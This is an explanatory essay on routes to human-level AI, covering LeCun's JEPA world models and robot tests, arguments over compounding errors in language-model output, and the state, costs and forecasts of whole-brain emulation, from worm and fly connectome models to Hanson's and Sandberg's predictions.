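LeCun's group at Meta spent about ten years trying to teach networks about the world by having them predict video pixels, and he calls the attempt a failure. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but nobody knows how to do this well for every possible next frame. Most of the detail in a frame is also unpredictable. Suppose 1,000 pixels show leaves that flicker at random between black (0) and white (1), while a white ball covers 10 pixels of a black path. The best guess for each leaf pixel is 0.5, which gives a total squared error of 250 that training can't remove. Predicting the ball in entirely the wrong place adds only 20.

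The joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a description of the scene instead of its pixels. One network, the encoder, turns an image into a set of numbers called its encoding. A second network, the predictor, takes the encoding of the visible part of a video and predicts the encoding of a missing part, such as a hidden region or the next moment. Training reduces the distance between the predicted encoding and the actual one. The encoder can therefore lower the error by dropping details that are hard to predict, such as fluttering leaves, and keeping predictable ones, such as a ball's path.

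It could also lower the error by giving every picture the same encoding. The predictor would then always be right, and the encoding would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. Some systems prevent it by pushing the encodings of different pictures apart during training. Meta's V-JEPA 2 takes its target encodings from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights. Gradient descent doesn't adjust the copy directly, so it can't simply move the targets to meet the predictions. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, adds a penalty to the error. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the formula, roughly, as

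error = ‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

where E is the encoder, P is the predictor, o is what the robot observes, a is its action and o′ is what it observes next. The term R(E) penalises encodings that are collapsing to a constant, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

A predictor that takes actions into account is a world model, and a robot can plan with it. Someone gives the robot a photograph of the goal, which the encoder turns into numbers. The planner tries hundreds of possible actions in the model, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, and then tries variations on them. After several rounds, the robot carries out the best first action, looks at the result and plans again. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s, LeCun told Fridman, but learning the model from video is new.

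### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings did not include rewards or show which attempts had succeeded. They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

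One rival was Octo, which learns to imitate recorded robot movements. The other was Cosmos, a video-generating model adapted to predict the results of a robot's actions. The researchers tested Cosmos in only one of the laboratories.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2, same lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
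| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2 also took only 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes for Cosmos, even though it considered ten times as many possibilities. These are good results for so little robot data, but each laboratory ran only ten trials per task. The researchers had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked well. For pick-and-place tasks, they also gave the robot photographs of two intermediate stages, so a person had done part of the planning.

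### Results since 2025

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate photographs. Working mostly at Meta, they trained world models of up to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The recordings included 6,692 hours with matching actions, about a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2 had. Prediction error fell smoothly with more computation, and a curve fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the error of the two largest, the kind of predictability to which language models owe much of their progress.

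On a real arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The comparison system π0.5, a robot controller that takes written instructions, scored 5%, 0% and 53% respectively. Zholus and colleagues warn that the two aren't directly comparable. They suspect π0.5 did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the robot data used to adapt it. The curve suggests that RoboJEPA's error is close to the lowest it can reach with its current training and data.

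Other groups add JEPA-style prediction to controllers that choose actions directly. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) outperformed π0.5 in its own tests with a real robot, and it learned to reopen the gripper and try again after a failed grasp. But it was worse at following instructions and sometimes picked up the wrong object. *La-JEPA* (2026), with a controller trained only on demonstrations of four tabletop tasks, did about as well as π0.5 on average across those tasks. π0.5 was better at the longest task, which involved setting out plates, a spoon and a fork.

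AMI Labs has committed $1.03 billion to the approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The article also reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May found current models still brittle. The company reveals little about its own progress, and ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, uses it as the main example of secrecy in the field. Outsiders therefore have to judge LeCun's approach mostly by other groups' robots, which can move a cup across a table but are still far from being able to clear the table after a meal.

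### Do errors in generated text compound?

LeCun also has a mathematical argument against language models. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't be right, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of error, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% only moves the problem to longer answers, since a 1,000-token answer is then right 37% of the time. In posts copied on the wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), LeCun concluded that better training can reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

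The arithmetic is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument needs three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". The error rate isn't uniform either. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens depended much on distant context. Some errors also matter little, since a poorly chosen synonym rarely makes a proof invalid.

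Recovery makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model goes wrong at 1% of steps, but once it has gone wrong, it has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and getting back on track. After a long run it will be on track with probability

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

and this figure stays the same whether the answer has 1,000 steps or a million. If the chance of recovery were only 0.1%, the result would be 9%, so the dispute is really about how well models correct themselves.

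*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by planting mistakes in models' reasoning. Every model recovered some of the time, but all except DeepSeek's R1 did noticeably worse than they had without them. R1's training had rewarded correct final answers, and therefore any checking that helped produce them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a less encouraging pattern in older models, where the weaker ones corrected a larger share of their own mistakes than a stronger one did, perhaps because a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

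An outside check helps much more. If a proof checker rejects every invalid step and the model gets three independent tries at each, the chance of failing a step falls from 1% to one in a million, and the model completes a 1,000-step proof 99.9% of the time. Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens while developing its algorithm for 3-SAT. If each token had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the model would have had about one chance in 1.2 million of succeeding. LeCun's formula therefore describes current models poorly when they are working on problems they can check. His worry remains reasonable for long tasks where nothing reveals a mistake, or where a mistake can't be undone.

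LeCun's own method has the same problem. V-JEPA 2 predicts several steps ahead by feeding its predictions back in as input, and Assran and colleagues report that these predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go. To correct for this, the robot observes the real scene again after every action, much as a programming agent runs its tests after every change.

### Where LeCun and Sutton differ

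LeCun and Sutton both think text is the wrong foundation, and both want a system that plans with a learned model of what its actions will do. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, traces the idea of world models partly to Sutton's 1991 work. The two men disagree about how a system should acquire such a model.

LeCun thinks we learn mostly by watching. In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argues, according to Wang's summary, that learning by acting in the real world is expensive and dangerous. He told Fridman that babies in their first few months can hardly influence the world, yet learn an enormous amount by observing it. Sutton thinks babies wave their hands to find out what happens. V-JEPA 2 is some evidence for LeCun, since after a million hours of video it needed only 62 hours of data about a robot arm's actions. But those 62 hours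 were essential, because video alone doesn't show which movement of the arm caused what. Sutton could add that the robot didn't choose any of those movements itself.

Reward matters much less to LeCun than to Sutton. LeCun's position paper proposes machines that pursue built-in objectives rather than external rewards, and V-JEPA 2's robot tries to make the scene match a photograph. This avoids the long search for a first reward, but someone has to supply the photograph, and few of the things people want are easy to photograph. Closeness to the goal can also be a misleading measure of progress. In simulation, RoboJEPA's smaller models left the arm stuck on the wrong side of a kitchen appliance that it needed to go around. A value function could help the robot accept such a detour, and *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) adds one to the planning. LeCun's and Sutton's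 approaches may be converging on this point.

LeCun and Sutton also face the same problem of finding larger units for planning. LeCun's favourite example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. He has to reach the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires getting out of his chair. He told Fridman that nobody knows how to train a system to find the right levels of description for itself. Sutton's options are a proposed way to do this, but they are still unproven. Sutton's complaint about fixed weights also applies to V-JEPA 2, because a failed grasp doesn't change its model.

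### World models inside current systems

LeCun's case would be weaker if language models already had good world models, and there is evidence that prediction alone can produce a world model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, the moves it predicted changed to match the new board state.

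Such models can also be less sound than they look. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan. The network gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. It also did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours.

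Today's largest models do better than this in simple worlds, as GPT-6 Astra's play in the ARC-AGI-3 games shows. According to Kahn, LeCun said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems can't build a world model that connects cause and effect. Astra's play is hard to reconcile with that claim.

A robot controlled by Cosmos couldn't pick up a cup, even though Cosmos had learned from 20 million hours of video. But Assran and colleagues believed theirs was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so the failure is weak evidence about what video models could do with more work. V-JEPA 2 was also better at predicting what a cook would do one second later. Its five best guesses included the right action about 40% of the time, averaged over the different actions, compared with 28% for the best earlier system, which used a language model several times larger.

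Demis Hassabis stands between LeCun and the companies LeCun calls "completely LLM-pilled". Speaking separately from LeCun at Davos, Hassabis also said that today's systems are "nowhere near" human-level AI. He said they still need to learn continually and from fewer examples, remember more, and reason and plan better. LeCun would start again from video, whereas Hassabis is still building Gemini and expects a breakthrough or two to supply what is missing.

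## What copying a brain requires and what has been done

Supporters of whole-brain emulation think it could produce human-level AI without the breakthroughs Hassabis says are missing. A human brain already does everything human-level AI would have to do, so a good enough copy running on a computer should do it too, even if nobody understood how it worked. Nobody has faithfully emulated any brain, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons.

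The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could write convincing new entries, but if you asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

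### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, mostly across chemical junctions called synapses. A map of neurons and their synapses is called a connectome. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the pictures and traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

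The second step turns each neuron and connection into equations. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used one of the simplest kinds for the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Each neuron has a voltage v, in millivolts, which follows

20 × (change in v per millisecond) = (−52 − v) + g

where g is the input from other neurons. Left alone, v drifts back to −52. A spike that arrives through one excitatory synapse adds 0.275 to g, one through an inhibitory synapse subtracts 0.275, and g then fades within a few milliseconds. If v rises above −45, the neuron fires and resets. A single synapse raises v by at most 0.04, so about 160 of them would have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

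The third step is to run these equations together, with a simulated body or at least simulated senses. An animal's movements change what it senses next, so a brain model without a body can't show most behaviour. Researchers also need recordings from living brains to set the numbers in the equations and to check that the model behaves like the original.

### What a connectome leaves out

Most of those numbers aren't in the connectome. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, which modellers use as a stand-in for connection strength. The real strength also depends on where the synapses are and which receptor molecules they contain. Neurons also differ in their ion channels, the pores that control their voltage, so two cells can respond differently to the same input. Some neurons are joined by electrical synapses, which are hard to see in the images. Some also release chemicals that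 spread beyond the synapse and change how whole circuits behave. The worm *C. elegans* makes more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one type of these chemicals.

A connectome also shows the brain at only one moment, so it doesn't show how the connections change with learning. An emulation with fixed connections might remember what the person knew at the time of the scan, but like a language model with fixed weights, it would form no lasting memories afterwards.

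Max Schons, who led the work on the report, thinks an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some non-neuronal cells, hormones and similar signals, and connections that change with use. He writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that no existing model has all of these. Nobody knows how much detail is enough. Jeffrey Brown, an MIT graduate student, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that researchers don't agree on what "good enough" means. Some would settle for a model that reproduces the recorded activity, while others insist on modeling the biophysics of each cell.

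### The numbers for a human brain

Telling synapses apart takes a resolution of about 10 nanometres. At that resolution, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ volume elements, and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹. At one byte each, the scan would take up 1.2 zettabytes, enough to fill 60 million 20-terabyte hard drives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which would be about two bytes per element. They also report that new methods can compress such images up to 128-fold.

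The finished connectome would be far smaller than the scan images. A human brain has more than 100 trillion connections, and storing 100 trillion of them at ten bytes each would take one petabyte, about a millionth the size of the scan.

The computing power required depends heavily on the level of detail. The best-known estimates come from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), and AI Impacts (2015) lists three of them. The last column below roughly converts the estimates into numbers of modern AI chips, based on Schons's estimate that 20,000 chips would supply about 10¹⁹ operations per second.

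| Level of detail | Operations per second | When the roadmap expected a supercomputer to manage it | Modern chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2,000 |
| Electrical processes within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 20 million |
| The cell's chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 20 billion |

The first forecast was close, since the American supercomputer Frontier reached 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022. Schons thinks simulating a human brain with simple neurons would take ten times that speed, or all 20,000 chips. AI companies already train models on larger clusters. If the electrical processes inside each neuron matter, no existing machine is nearly powerful enough.

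Even in simulations of simple neurons, chips spend most of their time waiting for data, so their raw speed isn't the main obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, taking two minutes for each second of brain activity. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, because MRI can't show individual neurons. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the number in a human brain. The project showed that computers can simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but it provided little evidence about whether the network would behave like one.

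### The worm after forty years

The worm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the traditional count. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed micrographs with coloured pens. They also had to combine images from several worms.

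Any laptop could run a simple model of the worm's 302 neurons, so sceptics often ask why nobody has emulated the worm. One reason is that its neurons are hard to record. The worm bends and twists as it crawls, and tracking software loses them. According to Schons, the best recordings capture about half of the neurons in a worm held still, and less than a third in one that moves freely. Most of the neurons also seem to use gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so the equations used to model the fly don't suit them.

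The wiring also only partly predicts the activity. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome suggested, because some of them travelled outside the synapses. Up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can vary between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much of that variation matters.

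The most complete model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, along with a soft body and 96 muscles. The simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it. The developers adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings, and they haven't yet included the other neurons or most of the worm's behaviour. Other researchers train neural networks to predict the recorded activity without simulating the biology. With data from 284 worms, one group could predict about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Predicting 180 steps would take data from an estimated 8,400 worms.

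Davy Deng, who works on brain emulation at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the worm shows a wiring diagram alone isn't enough. That seems right for the worm, but the worm is weaker evidence that emulation can't work, because nobody has had the recordings needed to set the numbers missing from the diagram, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains.

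### What the fly's wiring can predict

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons, but its wiring has proved more informative. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the FlyWire connectome of a whole female brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Proofreading took about 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. The map is still incomplete. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but for more than half of them, the receiving side was on a fragment that nobody had attached to a neuron. The map also omits electrical synapses.

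Shiu and colleagues built their model from this connectome. They classified each connection as excitatory or inhibitory based on which chemical the neuron was predicted to release. They treated the neurons as otherwise identical and adjusted only one number, the strength shared by all synapses.

They then switched on the neurons that taste sugar and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every simulation, but in only 1 of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random. This shows that the response depended on the real wiring. The response alone is a weak test, since they had chosen the adjustable number to produce it.

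A harder test used 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. The model predicted that activating 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did when researchers activated them with light in living flies. Four of the other 95 types also caused extension, though the model predicted they would not. The model therefore identified 10 of the 14 types that worked, with one false alarm. This is more informative than its 95% accuracy, because predicting no extension for every type would have scored 87%.

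The model's most impressive prediction was unexpected, because earlier research had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the fly tasted strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both parts. Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding those about the 106 neuron types.

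The missing information probably explains the model's failures. Every neuron in the model is silent until activated, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. The model therefore missed the role of Phantom, a neuron that seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed on Usnea, which appears to work through neuropeptides. Feeding and grooming are also among the fly's simpler behaviours, with fairly direct routes from the senses to the muscles.

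### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to a piece of banana, stopped to clean itself and ate. A simulated brain flickered beside it. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Contact with sugar or virtual dust activates sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that send the body commands such as "go forward" or "turn", and the body model carries them out. Its movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and called the visual activity in the video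 "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on the behaviour.

The body model could walk before anyone attached the brain. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn a command into coordinated leg movements, and Eon's model left them out. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that replacing the brain with a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

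Some of the criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed criteria for success.

In response, Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who says that any random network attached to the body in Eon's way might have produced a walking fly. Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He agreed that Eon's model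 wasn't a full copy and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

### A fairer test of the wiring

The obvious way to answer Turaga is to compare the real wiring with a scrambled version in the same body, without training. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, using a newer map that includes the nerve cord. They kept all of Shiu's settings and released simulated flies into nine arenas with a total of 32 smell sources, most of them behind walls.

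The flies with the real wiring reached 95% of the sources. Flies with scrambled wiring, in which every neuron kept its sign and number of connections but had different partners, reached 18%. The researchers also replayed the successful flies' leg commands with the starting direction turned by 30 degrees and the senses ignored. Those flies reached 2%, so success depended on reacting to the surroundings as well as on the wiring.

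This is much better evidence than Eon's video, but a hand-written rule did the steering by comparing the smell on the fly's left and right. The real wiring made the flies approach the smell only by supplying a number for how attractive it was. When the researchers set that number by hand in an arena with three smell sources, flies with scrambled wiring reached 2.55 of them on average, up from 0.1.

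The study shows how the missing information affects the simulation. Of 15 pathways with known functions, seven worked correctly without help. The neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump failed to activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because in a real fly the two are connected partly through electrical synapses, which the simulation lacked. When the researchers added a connection by hand, the signal went through. In the simulated brain's centre for learning smells, 68% of the main cells responded to any odour, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly.

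That excess activity also disrupted learning. The researchers added a rule that weakens certain synapses when the simulated fly receives a punishment signal. After training, the flies avoided the smell, but they did so even if the punishment had come without it, because the cells were active either way. The flies learned to connect the smell with the punishment only after the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its strength. That figure could not be read from the wiring diagram, so the researchers found it by adjusting the model until its activity matched the range they had set from recordings of real flies.

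### From the fly to larger brains

Better data for such adjustments are coming. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. They also described a preliminary dataset that combines wiring and activity from the same larval zebrafish brain. Zanichelli and colleagues consider such paired data essential and extremely rare.

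The largest mammalian example is MICrONS, published in 2025. The consortium recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue. The tissue contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's brain, and roughly four times as many detected synapses as the fly's brain. It is only 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons.

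A mouse neuron is much larger than a fly's, and Schons writes that proofreading one can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, proofreading all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million person-years. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that this proofreading would cost $7 to 21 billion, far more than the $200 to 300 million for taking the pictures. According to Schons, Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, has since reduced the human work about 80-fold, which would still leave some 17,500 person-years. The research organisation E11 Bio wants to reduce it further by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured labels, so that software can recognise the same cell from slice to slice.

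Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. The cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron to map a human brain for a billion dollars. Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome might cost a few hundred million dollars if proofreading becomes nearly automatic, and the first human one about $100 billion.

Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure, because microscopes can take as long as they need to image a dead brain, while activity has to be captured as it happens. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. In a mouse, the best methods can follow about a million neurons, or just over 1% of the total, sampling each around 20 times a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce almost a million times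 as much data, and researchers would have to get the sensors into the brain without damaging it.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to start with small animals, in which researchers can measure nearly everything, and learn to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. They would then apply those predictions to scans of larger brains. The plan is sensible, but everything beyond the fly depends on it, and Schons calls it speculative. He would spend about $100 million on a convincing emulation of an insect or young fish, about $1 billion on a mouse and tens of billions on a human, and he warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher. His figure for emulating a human brain is lower than his estimate for the connectome alone, so he must expect mapping to become much cheaper.

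He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals or people instead of copying one individual. That works best where brains are alike. Dorkenwald and colleagues found that their fly's wiring mostly matched an earlier map of another fly, but the main cells in the region used for learning smells varied a good deal. If human brains also differ most where they store what they have learned, a composite brain might have working senses and reflexes but no language or profession. It would have to learn those from experience, so its builders would need to know how the brain changes its connections.

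## Whether engineered AI or an emulated brain will come first

Most researchers expect engineered AI, meaning AI built from designed learning methods, to reach human level before any brain emulation does. One reason is that anyone who worked out how the brain changes its connections could build the same learning rule into an ordinary AI system, without scanning and copying a brain. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known dissenter and has bet money on emulation.

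### Birds and aeroplanes

People who expect engineered AI to come first often compare it with flight. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* imagines someone in 1900 guessing whether the first flying machines would have moving wings. Engineers who understood how birds stay in the air could apply that knowledge to a fixed wing, which is much simpler. Even a team that had nearly finished a mechanical bird could have turned it into an aeroplane. Similarly, a team trying to emulate a brain would probably learn enough to build a brain-like AI before it finished the emulation.

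One weakness of the comparison is that nobody has a theory of intelligence as useful as aerodynamics. This has turned out to matter less than it once seemed to. Language models work even though nobody fully understands how, because gradient descent finds details that engineers couldn't have written down.

Engineered systems are also useful long before they are finished. A chatbot that can do a tenth of someone's job can earn money to fund the next version, but a tenth of a human emulation can't do any of the job. By-products of emulation research, such as better microscopes, bring in far less. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a post that relies heavily on the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, puts annual spending at the low tens of millions of dollars for emulation and $100 to 200 billion for AI research and development, several thousand times as much. The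 success of language models has made this argument much stronger since the debate began.

### The arguments for emulation

Supporters of emulation point out that it doesn't require discovering the principles of intelligence, only measuring a brain that already works. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares this to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the program without understanding it.

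They also used to argue that emulation was more predictable. Researchers could list what it required and measure how far away they were, whereas nobody could say how many ideas engineered AI still lacked, or whether people could find them. That was a fair point, but the same uncertainty meant that engineered AI could have turned out to be much easier than emulation as well as much harder. Some supporters also hoped emulation would come first because they expected a copied person to be safer than an invented mind, but that isn't evidence that it would.

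Both of the main arguments are weaker now. Researchers still can't say exactly what engineered AI lacks, but they can see its scores rise on tests made for people and can often predict a large model's error from smaller ones. Emulation also looks less like purely a measurement problem. According to the 2026 post, the rules for how a neuron responds within milliseconds are well established, but those for how its connections change over hours and days are not. Mapping every synapse under a microscope destroys the tissue, so the map captures only one moment. Other microscopes can follow some synapses in a living brain, but in less detail and only to a depth of about a millimetre.

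To find those rules, researchers might have to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and examine the result, getting only one measurement from each neuron. The post estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. Small errors in the rules could matter. Drugs and minor genetic differences noticeably affect memory and mood, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person permanently on a drug.

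### Hanson's bet

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a world run by cheap brain emulations, which he calls ems. He expected them within about a century, when other AI would be less than halfway to human level. He based his estimate for other AI on asking researchers how far their subfields had come in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human level, and at that pace the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

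Hanson's more interesting argument is that a new kind of mind would have a large advantage if it inherited the human mind's many detailed adaptations, instead of needing designers to reinvent them. Cities, languages and legal codes have built up so many adaptations that people nearly always modify them rather than start again. He thinks the human mind is an extreme case of this, and that the world economy has adapted to it in turn.

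On this basis he made an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox. They will settle it once artificial minds of at least human level directly control more computing power than people do. Hanson wins if emulations, or systems closely based on them, control most of that power. The stake is whatever $3,000 invested in a stock-market fund is worth by then.

In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson raised his estimate of the chance that his book would be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. He argued that mental work is so varied that software would take it over gradually, and that no single team would "invent" a system that could do nearly all of it. He expected plenty of jobs to remain for ems when they arrived.

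Hanson's forecast of two to four centuries looks far too long now that a single language model can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. But his argument about inheritance has held up surprisingly well, because language models inherit a great deal of detail from people. They get it from writing, which was already digital and which nobody had to understand before training a network on it. Hanson may have been right that inheriting this detail is easier than reinventing it, but wrong that it would take a brain scan. If so, his argument also counts against Sutton's plan to do without human text.

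AISafety.info reports that as of 2024, Hanson still expected emulated brains to arrive before other forms of cheap human-level AI. He has a second bet on the question, with Matthew Barnett. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning in Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and a much higher figure is hard to justify.

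### Sandberg's forecast

The best-known forecast for emulation comes from Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that an emulation needs an affordable computer, a good enough scan, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The last of these to arrive sets the date:

arrival = latest of (computing ready, scanning ready, neuroscience ready)

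His program picked the three dates at random 100,000 times, within limits he thought reasonable. He assumed, for example, that serious research would start within 30 years and that scanning would then take about a decade. In one run, scanning might be ready in 2036, neuroscience in 2049 and computing in 2058, so the emulation would arrive in 2058.

Among the runs that produced an emulation, a quarter did so before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. The chance of one before 2040 was 2.4%. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became good enough. The forecast assumes that emulation is possible in principle. Sandberg acknowledges that the model mostly combines his own guesses, so the 2064 date is best read as an informed opinion.

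Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that computing costs stopped falling by about 2040 in an earlier version of Sandberg's forecast, which had a median of 2059. Sandberg later used different data and tried a curve with no such floor, but these choices didn't drastically change his conclusions.

Computing was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's runs, partly because he assumed that a project would spend at most $1 billion on it. Since the AI boom, AI companies have been spending many times that on chips, and a simulation with simple neurons would fit on machines they already own. Scanning and neuroscience are therefore more likely to hold emulation back, which might mean less warning before a human brain is emulated. If computers were the obstacle, people would see emulated animals years before an emulated human, but a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly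 after a long period of apparent failure.

Schons is somewhat more optimistic than Sandberg. In a passage that the 2026 post quotes, he suggests the 2030s for a convincing mouse emulation and the late 2040s for the first human one, if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The post broadly agrees but predicts that even the first human emulation would be a generic brain that couldn't learn. It also predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

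### What an emulated worker would cost

The post estimates that scanning a human brain would cost around $4 billion with fast optical microscopes and chemically swollen tissue, though nobody has yet made this combination work at the required resolution. Electron microscopes would raise the cost to about $100 billion. Running the emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

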